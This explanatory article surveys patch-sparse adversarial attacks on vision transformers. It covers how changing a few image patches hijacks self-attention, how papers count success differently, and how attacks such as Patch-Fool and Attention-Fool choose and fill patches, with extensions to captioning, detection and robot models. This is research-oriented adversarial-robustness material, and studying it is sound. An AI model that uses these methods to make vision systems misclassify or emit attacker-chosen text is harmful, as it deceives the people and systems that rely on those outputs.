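# Patch-sparse adversarial attacks on vision transformers: how few changed image patches can control the output

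## What does a patch-sparse attack change, and how is its success counted?

A patch-sparse adversarial attack changes a few of the small squares, or patches, into which a vision transformer divides an image, so that the model misclassifies the image or writes what the attacker wants. A vision transformer is a neural network that can classify images on its own, and it also processes the images in many systems that generate text about pictures. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged but is often allowed to give the chosen patches any colours, so the change is small in area but usually visible. The number of patches needed depends on the model, on what the attacker knows and, to a surprising degree, on how a given paper counts a success.

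### The patch grid

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels. The model lists each patch's colour values in a row, multiplies them by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the grid. The result is a token, the unit on which all later layers operate, as a language model operates on words or pieces of words.

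An image of H by W pixels, divided into patches of P by P pixels, has N = HW/P² patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues keep the patch size fixed for larger images, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels has 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches.

One image patch holds 256 pixels, which is 0.51% of a 224×224 image but 0.17% of a 384×384 image, so a one-patch limit is much tighter on a 384-pixel model. Some comparisons don't adjust for this, but *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) does, by allowing three patches on its 384-pixel model for every one on its 224-pixel models.

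Many vision transformers add a class token to the patch tokens. This token is a learned vector that corresponds to no part of the image, and the classifier's final layer uses it to predict the class. With the class token, a 384-pixel image produces 577 tokens, which explains the count in *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026). *CaptionFool* describes changing 7 out of 577 image patches, but the image and patch sizes in its appendix give only 576 patches that an attack could change, though the share is 1.2% with either total.

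### How tokens exchange information

Between input and output stands a stack of layers, twelve in the base-size model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. In each layer the tokens exchange information through self-attention, an operation at the centre of the transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for machine translation. The layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the average of all values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

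$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, adds their combined output to the token's previous state, and then passes each token separately through a small network.

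In a vision transformer, any token can use information from any other from the first layer. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, combines only neighbouring positions in each layer, so it needs many layers to connect distant ones.

A captioning model adds a text decoder to such an image encoder. In *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), the encoder turns the image into tokens, and the decoder writes the caption one text token at a time. At each step, the decoder applies attention to the words it has already produced and then to the encoder's output. The second operation, called cross-attention, takes its queries from the text and its keys and values from the image, so a change to one image patch can affect every word of the caption. Li and colleagues trained the model first at 224 pixels and fine-tuned it at 384, which is where Parekh's 577 comes from. BLIP's successor, BLIP-2,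 connects a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model without changing either. That encoder is also typically a vision transformer, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models (models that take an image, often with text, and generate text).

### What the attacker may change, know and want

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model err. In the most common setting, the attacker may alter every pixel, but each only by an amount a person would hardly notice. Patch-sparse attacks instead limit how many image patches may change. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) confines all changes to one or a few patches but sets no limit on perturbation strength, which is how far a changed pixel may move from its original value.

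Joshi and colleagues define the limit formally by dividing the image into equal blocks, K of which the attacker may alter. If each block is a 16 by 16 image patch, K is the patch budget, and K = 1 lets the attacker change up to 256 pixels. The same definition describes a pixel-sparse attack if each block is a single pixel; the attacker can then change k pixels anywhere in the image, where k is the pixel budget. Attacks between these two cases vary in perturbation density, the share of pixels changed within each attacked patch. The basic attack of Fu and colleagues uses the maximum density and strength, but they also tested versions that reduce one or the other.

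Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how slightly changing each pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, such as the score for each class, and a hard-label attacker sees only the final answer. In practice, these categories are less distinct. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) calls an attack black-box when the attacker optimises it on four models and then tests it on a fifth that they couldn't access during optimisation. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had already listed intermediate cases, including an attacker who lacks the model but has similar training data and can train a substitute.

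An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs one particular output. Either kind of attack can compute a new perturbation for each image or use a universal perturbation, a single fixed change used on every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires only that this change alter the predicted label on most images, with a threshold that the attacker sets.

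How much of an image an attacker must change depends strongly on these conditions, so a patch count means almost nothing without its threat model. Brown and colleagues note that a universal, targeted, black-box attack needs a far larger area than an untargeted white-box attack on one image. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) uses a white-box method because universal and black-box attacks achieve very little with a single image patch.

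### Image patches and stickers

"Patch" has a second meaning in this field. An adversarial patch is a contiguous region that an attacker designs, such as a printed sticker. It can have any size and position, so it need not match the model's grid.

A sticker of 16 by 16 pixels has the same area as one image patch. If it lines up with the grid, it replaces one image patch completely and changes one input token. If it is shifted eight pixels to the right and eight pixels down, it covers 64 pixels in each of four image patches. The attacker still changes 256 pixels, but this now alters four input tokens, and each of the four image patches keeps three quarters of its original pixels. The patch budget rises from 1 to 4, while the density falls from 100% to 25%.

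Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small, a compact vision transformer, on 61.5% of images with one grid-aligned square, but on 47.9% when they placed a square of the same size at random. They call both squares an "adversarial patch", and this usage makes papers in this area easy to misread. A patch-sparse attack can also change squares that are too far apart for one small sticker to cover. With K = 4, for example, it may change one square near each corner of the image.

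### Three measures of success

Robust accuracy, which Joshi and colleagues and Fu and colleagues report, is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a low value means a strong attack. The fooling rate, which Gu and colleagues use, is the share of originally correctly classified images that the model misclassifies under attack, so a high value means a strong attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves the stated goal, so its meaning depends on the goal the paper names.

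An invented example shows how much measures of an attack's success can differ. A classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. None of the 1,000 images shows a toaster, and an attacker perturbs all of them to get the label "toaster". After the attack, the classifier still labels 200 of the 800 correctly but gets the other 600 wrong. It also still mislabels the 200 images it got wrong before the attack, though it gives 100 of them a different wrong label. In total, it labels 300 images "toaster".

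| Measure | Images counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 800 correct | 1,000 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 still correct | 1,000 | 20% |
| Fooling rate | 600 newly wrong | 800 | 75% |
| Share of labels changed | 700 with a new label | 1,000 | 70% |
| Attack success rate, goal "toaster" | 300 labelled "toaster" | 1,000 | 30% |

Robust accuracy and fooling rate convert into each other if one knows the accuracy before the attack:

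robust accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − fooling rate)

Here, 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The formula assumes that images the model misclassified before the attack remain misclassified. A common mistake is to calculate the fooling rate by subtracting robust accuracy from 100%. In this case that gives 80%, which wrongly includes 200 images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Starting accuracy also matters when comparing models. A second classifier that starts at 60% and also ends at 20% has a fooling rate of only 67%, although both models have the same robust accuracy. Joshi and colleagues report both starting and robust accuracy, so readers can calculate the fooling rate themselves.

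No such formula exists for a targeted attack success rate. The 300 images labeled "toaster" are misclassified, but the other 700 could be right or wrong.

Definitions of success also differ between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", which counts every changed label, including a change from one wrong label to another, and corresponds to the fourth row of the table. Gu and colleagues measure success only on images that both models being compared classify correctly before the attack. This makes the comparison fair but probably favours easier images, so their figures can only be converted approximately into robust accuracy.

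The studies also differ in sample size. Gu and colleagues average each score for adversarial patches over about 19,600 images, while Fu and colleagues use 2,500 and Joshi and colleagues use 300. Parekh tests on 50 unseen images, so a single image changes the result for one target word by two percentage points.

### Where these attacks come from

Attacks that change only a small part of an image are older than vision transformers. In a paper published in 2016, Papernot and colleagues made a network that classifies handwritten digits output a chosen wrong digit in 97% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average. Some later pixel-sparse attacks changed only a single pixel in very small images.

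Brown and colleagues introduced the printed adversarial patch in December 2017, and *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits them with the first attack of this kind. They photographed a banana on a table, and a convolutional network classified the image as a banana with 97% confidence. When they placed a sticker beside the banana, the network classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. The sticker was universal, targeted and plainly visible. They argued that an attacker may not mind being conspicuous, since many systems process images that no person checks. They also disguised a version as a tie-dye peace sign and found that it kept much of its effect.

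Early studies of vision transformers mostly tested perturbations across the whole image, and several found the transformers at least as robust as convolutional networks. Joshi and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues challenged that finding in 2021 and 2022 with attacks aligned to the token grid. Most of the patch counts for classifiers still date from those two years. Parekh's March 2026 preprint extended the method to generated captions with a universal, targeted, white-box attack on BLIP, then four years old.

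## Why can one image patch sway the whole model?

For a 224-pixel image, each attention layer computes weighted averages over 197 tokens (196 image patches and the class token). Changing one patch can move such an average a great deal because the weights depend on the image, and the patch influences its own weight. An attack can raise that weight from half a percent, where the change would barely affect the average, to nearly 100%.

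### Two routes through self-attention

In a single attention head, token i receives the sum

$$o_i=\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here v_j is the value of token j, and a_ij is the weight that the softmax computes from the query-key score s_ij. An attacker who changes patch k can alter both its value v_k, which the patch passes on to the other tokens, and its key. Changing the key changes the scores s_ik, which determine how much weight the patch receives. The patch's query changes too, but within the layer this affects only what its own token collects from the others.

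Suppose all 197 scores are equal, so each token gets 0.51% of the attention. If one token's score rises by s, its share becomes e^s/(e^s + 196). The last column of the table below adds an invented feature that counts as evidence for the correct class, with a value of 1 for every clean token and −3 for the attacked token.

| Increase in the patch's score | Weight among 197 tokens | Weight among 577 tokens | Average on the feature (197 tokens) |
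|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 43% | 20% | −0.72 |
| 8 | 94% | 84% | −2.75 |
| 10 | 99% | 97% | −2.96 |

With equal weights, the attacked token would need a value below −196 to turn the average negative. Values of that size are hard to produce because a normalisation step before each attention layer rescales every token's vector. Once the score has risen by 5, any value below −1.3 is enough. The key route therefore multiplies the effect of the value route. The key route has no effect on its own in this example, because if the attacked token also had the value 1, the average would stay at 1 whatever the weights. In a real image the tokens differ, so concentrating the weight on one also removes information the others would have supplied.

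Using more tokens gives little protection, because a patch's attention weight grows exponentially with its score. A 384-pixel model has almost three times as many tokens as a 224-pixel model, but the patch's score needs to be only about 1.1 higher to reach the same weight.

### What makes it cheap to draw the weight

Whether an attacker can raise a score by 5 or 10 depends on the model. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Give Me Your Attention*, using a synthetic setting with one attention head. They drew the token vectors at random, each entry with mean μ and variance 1, and let the attacker change one token by at most ε per entry. They counted the attack as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token's key a weight of 0.99 or more. With 197 tokens and otherwise equal scores, reaching a weight of 0.99 requires raising the token's score by about 9.9.

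The query and key matrices in this setting are as simple as possible: they multiply each vector by −w and w respectively. If the attacker lowers every entry of the chosen token by ε, its score for a typical query rises by roughly

$$\Delta s\approx w^{2}\,\mu\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{d_k}$$

where d_k is again the number of entries in a key. The formula follows directly from the set-up, and it contains all three conditions that Lovisotto and colleagues found to make the attack cheaper. Large projection weights w amplify each small change. A high dimension d_k allows many small changes to add up. Uncentred inputs, meaning inputs with a mean far from zero, separate the queries from the keys.

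The last condition is the least obvious. When μ is large, the queries form one tight cluster and the keys form another some distance away. All the queries then lie in nearly the same direction from the keys, so moving a key in that direction raises its score for every query at once. If μ is near zero, the queries point in all directions, and moving a key towards some of them moves it away from others.

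The formula describes the gain for an average query. Larger weights also spread the scores of the untouched keys more widely, so the ε an attack needs to succeed shrinks more slowly than the formula implies.

Trained vision transformers seem to meet all three conditions. Their keys have many entries by design. The normalisation before each attention layer usually includes a learned shift that moves the inputs away from zero, and many implementations add separate learned constants to queries and keys, which has a similar effect. To measure the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix, which is the greatest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. In the synthetic setting, this value is w². In the first layer of DeiT-B, a base-size vision transformer, training raises it from 0.80 to 175.28. In ViT-B, which has the same architecture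 but a different training recipe, it reaches 60.96. The values fall in deeper layers, to 28.72 for DeiT-B and 4.83 for ViT-B in the sixth, but remain well above those of an untrained model.

These numbers show that an attack through the keys is possible, but they don't indicate which model is more vulnerable. DeiT-B has the larger singular value in all six layers listed, yet the paper's strongest attack with one patch in the corner of the image leaves it with 13.1% robust accuracy, compared with 0.1% for ViT-B. The synthetic setting also lets the attacker control a token's vector directly, whereas a real attacker can only do so through pixel colours and has to influence many heads in many layers with the same 256 pixels.

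### Why ordinary gradients neglect the key route

A white-box attacker normally follows the gradient of the classification loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Lovisotto and colleagues split the gradient of an attention head into two parts, one through the values with the attention weights held fixed, and one through the attention weights. In the first six layers of several ViT and DeiT models, the second part was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that follows the sum of both parts is therefore guided mostly by the patch's effect on the values and almost ignores its effect on the attention weights.

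The neglect is weaker near the output. In the twelfth layer, the median ratio between the two parts over 100 images was 0.10 to 0.47, depending on the model, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 in most earlier layers.

In the example with 197 equal scores, the weight initially rises by only about half a percentage point per unit of score. A straight-line extrapolation predicts a weight of 4.5% after an increase of 8, but the true weight is 94%. Because most of the gain comes late, an attack that takes small steps in the locally best direction may never reach it.

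Lovisotto and colleagues added a loss term that rewards high pre-softmax attention scores for the attacked token's key. With the same patch position and number of steps, this reduced ViT-B's robust accuracy from 13.5% to 5.0%. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of vision transformers because the attacks in those studies largely failed to exploit these scores.

### A test on object detection

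DETR, a model that finds and labels objects in a photograph, provides the clearest demonstration of the key route. It passes the image through a convolutional network, then applies a transformer to the resulting grid of features. Its tokens are cells of that grid, at least 625 per image in the standard versions, so unlike the tokens of a pure vision transformer, they don't correspond to single image patches.

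Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64 by 64 pixel patch near the top left corner of each of 100 test images. The patch covered less than 0.64% of each image and was designed to make the model miss objects everywhere else. They measured success by mean average precision, the usual score for object detection, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. To exclude purely local damage, they left out every detection box more than half inside the patch.

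For the DETR version built on the convolutional network ResNet-101, mean average precision was 54.41 on clean images. An ordinary attack on the model's output lowered it to 31.76. Adding the attention term lowered it to 2.07, which means that the model missed almost everything. A third patch, optimised only to draw attention in the first transformer layer, with no target for the model's output, lowered it to 2.05.

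The attention term alone was less effective on the three other versions of DETR, leaving scores between 10.18 and 29.52 with the same patch size. Across the four models and three patch sizes, it beat the ordinary attack in nine of twelve cases. The three exceptions all involved models built on the smaller ResNet-50.

A control experiment traced the damage to a single token. In the feature grid of each patched image, the researchers replaced only the targeted cell with the same cell from the clean image. On the ResNet-101 model, mean average precision recovered from 2.05 to 50.71. Under the ordinary attack, the same swap raised it only from 31.76 to 33.35, so that attack must have worked through other tokens.

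This is strong evidence that one token among hundreds can disable the whole model. It is weaker evidence about the separate roles of the key and value, because the swap restored both. The goal of making a detector miss objects also suits a method that only diverts attention. A detector only has to lose information about an object to miss it, whereas a classifier always outputs some class and may still have enough information to choose the right one after its attention is diverted.

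### Where the attention goes in an attacked classifier

Gu and colleagues compared the effects of adversarial patches and natural corruptions, such as noise or blur, on classifiers. They applied 15 types of corruption at the highest severity to randomly chosen image patches. DeiT-small was more robust to these corruptions than ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size trained in the same way. With 160 of the 196 patches corrupted, the fooling rate was 22.1% for DeiT-small and 43.4% for ResNet-50.

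They then used attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the final result. In the resulting maps, naturally corrupted patches drew much less weight than the intact parts of the object, while adversarial patches drew a large share. The attacker therefore can't rely on meaningless pixels and has to find particular ones that give the token a key that draws attention. The same mechanism that gives ordinary damage little weight then gives the adversarial patch a lot.

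The rollout maps illustrate the effect on selected images. Gu and colleagues quantify it with the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. On DeiT-small, the attacked patch accounted for 1.98% of the summed gradient, about four times its share of the image area. On ResNet-50, it accounted for 0.42%, slightly less than its share. The largest gradient value lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet-50.

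The patch clearly becomes more influential, but these figures are far below the attention weight close to 1 that Gu and colleagues assume for the attacked patch in their theoretical argument. They also observe that most of the gradient on DeiT remains on the object. This isn't a contradiction, because gradients and attention weights are different quantities, but it remains unclear how much attention weight a typical successful patch receives.

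Fu and colleagues compared how DeiT-small's attention maps changed under a faint perturbation of the whole image and under their own attack on a single patch. The faint perturbation changed the maps little, even in deep layers, whereas the single-patch attack changed them substantially. This fits the view that self-attention is robust to small changes across all tokens but sensitive to a large change in one token.

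*DRIFT* (2026) measures how much attention an adversarial patch draws in π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The patch covers 3.5% of the 256 image tokens. On the clean image, this region received 1.7% of the attention from the instruction word "bowl" to the image, averaged over layers and heads. With the patch in place, the share was 28–33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt to grasp the bowl. Because these are averages, the patch may receive nearly all of this attention in some heads.

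### Models without global attention

If the key route explains the vulnerability, models that lack it should be harder to attack with one patch. Gu and colleagues tested this on several architectures that they trained under the same conditions.

MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same patches as a vision transformer but has no attention. It mixes the patches with weights that stay fixed after training, so an attacked patch can change what it passes on but not how much weight it gets. With one attacked patch, the base-size MLP-Mixer had a fooling rate of 31.36%, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50 and 61.5% for DeiT-small in the main experiment.

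Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within small windows of the image, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues conjecture that a single patch can't control Swin's attention because it reaches only the tokens in its own window, and the windows shift from one layer to the next. LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with attention, was between the convolutional networks and the vision transformers in robustness. Spreading the attention weights more evenly made DeiT and LeViT more robust but hardly changed Swin, which is consistent with attention not being Swin's weak point.

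The pattern supports the explanation but doesn't show that attention is the only cause, because these architectures differ in more than one way. One patch still fools MLP-Mixer on almost a third of the images, so a considerable part of the damage evidently doesn't require a change in the weights.

Global attention does not make a model weaker against every attack. When Fu and colleagues perturbed whole images, Swin and LeViT were more vulnerable than plain vision transformers, although they still did better than convolutional networks of comparable size. Access to all tokens apparently helps a model withstand many small errors, but also leaves it vulnerable to a single large one.

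Later work on object detection confirms that the form of attention matters. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), patch attacks that draw all queries to one token are specific to global dot-product attention, the type in the formula above. In deformable attention, each query attends to only a handful of keys, chosen according to the query's content, so no single token is within reach of all queries. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025) shows that a more complicated attack still works, using two patches together. A source patch redirects the queries towards one region of the image, and a target patch in that region corrupts the model's output.

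### Does the drawn attention cause the error?

An attacked patch could draw attention because it has become important to the wrong answer, in which case the attention would accompany the error without causing it. Deliberately increasing the attention to a patch and checking whether errors follow is more informative than examining attention maps of attacked images, which would look the same whether or not the attention caused the error.

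Drawing attention to the patch strengthened the attack on DETR, but the results on DeiT-B were mixed. Lovisotto and colleagues tested DeiT-B on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the strongest version of their optimiser. With one patch in the corner, the ordinary attack left a robust accuracy of 16.8%. Adding a term that draws the attention of all queries to the patch raised this to 19.3%, so the attack became slightly weaker. That difference of 25 images might be partly chance, but with the patch in the centre, the same change raised robust accuracy by more, from 20.9% to 28.5%.

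However, when the extra term concerned only the query of the class token, from which the model computes its answer, robust accuracy fell to 13.1% with the patch in the corner and to 11.7% with the patch in the centre. The total attention a patch draws apparently matters less than whether it draws the attention that leads to the output. Targeting other queries as well may even weaken the attack, because the same 256 pixels have to serve both purposes.

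Fu and colleagues found a stronger form of this conflict. Their one-patch attack on DeiT-B left a robust accuracy of 22.12% without any attention term. Adding such a term raised it to 63.46%, making the attack much weaker. They then removed the part of the attention gradient that pointed against the gradient of the classification loss, and robust accuracy fell to 18.95%, slightly below the original 22.12%. They attributed the failure of the simple sum to poor convergence. That is plausible, and it means that when combining two goals fails, the cause may lie as much in the optimiser as in the model. But the two gradients would not conflict so often if drawing more attention always brought the model closer to an error.

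These results fit the arithmetic at the start of this section, in which the attention weight multiplies the value a patch passes on. High attention makes a harmful value far more damaging. In a detector, losing information from other patches can be enough by itself to disrupt the output, but in a classifier, a patch that draws attention has little effect unless the value it passes on is also harmful.

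A patch can also succeed without drawing high attention in every layer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* that adversarial patches are active in only a few layers. Lovisotto and colleagues obtained wrong classifications from patches that hardly changed the attention in the last layer, so an attention map of that layer alone can miss a successful attack.

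*Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) adds a second patch to draw high attention scores away from the adversarial one, and the original attack keeps much of its effect. An attacked patch therefore needs some attention weight to influence the answer, but it doesn't need the most.

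## How does an attacker choose the patches and fill them?

A patch-sparse attack involves two decisions: which K image patches to change, and what colours to put in them. For a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y, both decisions appear in one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{S,\;E}\; L\big(f(x+m_S\odot E),\,y\big)\qquad\text{with } |S|\le K$$

S is the set of chosen patches, and E contains a proposed change for every pixel. The mask m_S is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying E by m_S entry by entry (⊙) removes every change outside those patches. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead raises the probability of a class they have chosen.

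Filling the patches is easier than choosing them. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker has 768 numbers to adjust per patch. These numbers can change gradually, and the gradient shows in which direction to change them. The choice of patches has no such gradient, because a patch is either in the set or outside it. An attacker who changes one patch (K = 1) could try all 196 patches of a 224 × 224 pixel image, but with four patches (K = 4) there are about 60 million possible sets. Each set needs its own filling, so at one second per set the search would take almost two years for a single image.

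The two problems also depend on each other, since the best place for a patch depends on what the attacker can put there. The main attacks on vision transformers avoid the full search. Joshi et al. and Fu et al. choose the patches by a score computed on the clean image and then fill them. Lovisotto et al. fix the location in advance and choose only the contents.

### The token attack: ranking by gradient

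The token attack of Joshi and colleagues scores each patch b by the length of the loss gradient over its pixels:

$$g_b=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in b}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}}$$

The attacker computes this score once, on the clean image, and keeps the K patches with the highest values. They then change the pixels in those patches along the gradient, step by step, until the label changes or they reach a step limit. If the attacker also wants to limit perturbation strength, after each step they pull back any pixel that has changed too much. To find the smallest K that works for an image, Joshi and colleagues repeat the procedure with one patch, then two, and so on.

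This ranking can be inaccurate when perturbation strength is unlimited, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while the attacker may turn a black pixel white. As one patch changes, the loss may rise steeply at first but soon level off, while changing another patch may have little effect at first but eventually raise the loss much more. The ranking also treats patches separately, so the attacker may choose two that have largely the same effect.

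### Patch-Fool: ranking by attention

Fu and colleagues call their attack Patch-Fool. It ranks patches by the attention they receive in one layer of the model, added up over all heads h and all tokens i:

$$r_j=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

In each head, the attention weights that a token distributes add up to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1 per head. A patch that receives a total of 4 per head gets four times the average.

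The ranking uses the fifth layer by default. In deeper layers, a token contains so much information from other tokens that it represents its own image patch poorly. Among the early layers, the choice seems to matter little. One-patch attacks on DeiT-B left between 21.03% and 23.96% robust accuracy when the ranking used any of the first six layers. Fu and colleagues report 21.03% for the fifth layer in this test but 22.12% for what appears to be the same attack elsewhere, so a difference of about one point means little.

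Choosing a patch that already receives a lot of attention helps the attacker only modestly. In the earlier example with 197 tokens, a patch with four times the average weight gets about 2% of the attention. Its score is 1.4 units higher than that of an average patch, which needs an increase of 8 units to reach 94% of the attention.

To fill the patch, Fu and colleagues add an attention term to the classification loss:

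$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\alpha\sum_{l}A_l$$

A_l is the total attention that the attacked patch receives in layer l, and α sets how much this counts. The gradients of the two parts can point in opposing directions. If g is the gradient of L and g_l that of A_l, they conflict when their dot product is negative. Patch-Fool then replaces g_l with

$$g_l-\frac{g\cdot g_l}{\lVert g\rVert^{2}}\,g$$

which removes the part of g_l that points against g. Suppose the patch had only two adjustable values, with g = (1, 0), g_l = (−2, 3) and α = 1. The plain sum is (−1, 3), so a small step along it would lower the first value and reduce the classification loss. The correction changes g_l to (0, 3), and the new sum, (1, 3), increases both quantities. Patch-Fool applies this test to every layer separately and leaves g_l unchanged where the two gradients agree.

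In the earlier one-patch results for DeiT-B, the plain sum made the attack much weaker. The corrected sum made it only about three points stronger than with the classification loss alone.

### Attention-Fool: a loss before the softmax

The attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, Attention-Fool, also adds an attention term to the classification loss, but computes it from the query-key scores before the softmax turns them into weights. For the attacked patch k in one head, the term is the average score over all n queries:

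$$\ell_h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{ik}$$

The difference matters because the weight of an average patch barely responds to a small increase in its score. At attention weight a, the rate of increase is a(1 − a), which is 0.005 at a weight of 0.5% and 0.25 at 50%. If the loss is defined on the weights, as in Patch-Fool, the gradient is therefore about 50 times smaller at the start, when the attack most needs to raise the patch's weight, than at a weight of 50%. Increasing α doesn't solve this, because it also amplifies the gradient from heads where the patch already has substantial weight. A loss defined on the scores avoids the problem because its slope is the same at every weight.

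The constant slope also means that the score can keep growing after the weight has reached nearly 100%, so the attack may keep raising the score of a head where there is nothing left to gain.

Attention-Fool combines the scores from many attention heads and layers into one number. Lovisotto and colleagues first rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1 so that the heads are comparable. They then take a smooth maximum (the logarithm of the sum of exponentials) across the heads in each layer, and again across layers. This gives more weight to the heads with the highest scores, whereas a plain average could favour many small increases that have little effect. A variant uses the score for the class token's query instead of the average over all queries.

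The comparison of fillings used 1,000 ImageNet images, always with one image patch in the top left corner. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one.

| Method of filling | ViT-B | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 69.4 | 82.0 |
| Classification loss, no momentum | 13.5 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
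| Classification loss, momentum | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Patch-Fool loss, momentum | 17.5 | 3.2 | 52.9 |
| Attention-Fool, all queries, momentum | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Attention-Fool, class token, momentum | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

Patch-Fool's loss did worse here than the classification loss alone. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the weak gradient behind the softmax, which may partly explain it. But the jump on DeiT-B from 16.8% to 52.9% closely resembles what Fu and colleagues found when they added the attention term without correcting conflicts. Lovisotto and colleagues mention two changes to Patch-Fool, a fixed patch position and a different optimiser, and it isn't clear whether they kept the correction. If they didn't, the comparison is unfair to the complete attack.

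The table also shows that a better optimiser strengthens the attack even without an attention term. Momentum alone lowered robust accuracy by 19.2 points on DeiT-B and 18.3 on DeiT-tiny, while adding the class-token term without momentum lowered it by only 2.3 and 8.1 points. On ViT-B the two changes lowered it by similar amounts, 10.4 and 10.9 points. Some of these models' apparent robustness was therefore due to weak optimisation in the attack.

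### How much does the choice of patch matter?

Fu and colleagues tested the choice separately by filling every patch with the classification loss alone. They compared a random patch, the patch with the largest average gradient per pixel and the patch with the most attention. The results for one patch, again as robust accuracy in per cent, are:

| Model | Random | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
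| DeiT-tiny | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-small | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | n/a |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | n/a |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | n/a |

On the transformers, ranking patches by attention improved on a random choice by only 1.2 to 2.6 points, which on DeiT-small is about 29 images out of 2,500. Ranking by gradient was worse than a random choice on the two smaller transformers, probably because the gradient of the clean image poorly predicts the effect of a large change. On the convolutional networks, the gradient ranking strengthened the attack by 7.6 to 9.5 points. With two or more patches, the three choices differ by less than one point on the transformers, but robust accuracy is then so low that the attack has little left to gain.

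The filling affects accuracy far more than the choice of patch. A DeiT-small trained by Gu and colleagues classified 79.85% of clean images correctly. In Fu and colleagues' test, a model of the same design classified only 7.41% correctly when one random patch had an optimised filling. Ordinary noise or blur in four random patches hardly affected Gu and colleagues' models, so losing a patch's original content alone can't explain the drop.

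Comparing the two studies also suggests that the filling procedure matters much more than any of the rankings. Gu and colleagues did not rank patches either, and their fooling rate of 61.5% on DeiT-small corresponds to roughly 31% robust accuracy. Fu and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 7.41% with random patches. The conversion from fooling rate is approximate and the studies used different images, but the gap is more than 20 points.

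### Does the position matter?

Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate for each position in the grid. The rate was similar everywhere on DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, including the corners, but peaked at the centre on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

The central peak seems to come from the architecture rather than from the images, even though the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre. ResNet-18's fooling rate still peaked at the centre on images with the main object in a corner, and DeiT-tiny's map stayed flat on images with a central object. In a convolutional network, a central pixel can influence more of the later units than a pixel at the edge, while global attention gives no position such an advantage.

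Lovisotto and colleagues found that one patch fixed in the corner left ResNet-50 with 49.0% robust accuracy, far more than ViT-B or DeiT-B. They note that a central patch might have done more damage to the convolutional network. Fixing the patch in a corner weakens the attack only slightly on a transformer but probably a good deal on ResNet-50, so it exaggerates the difference in robustness between them.

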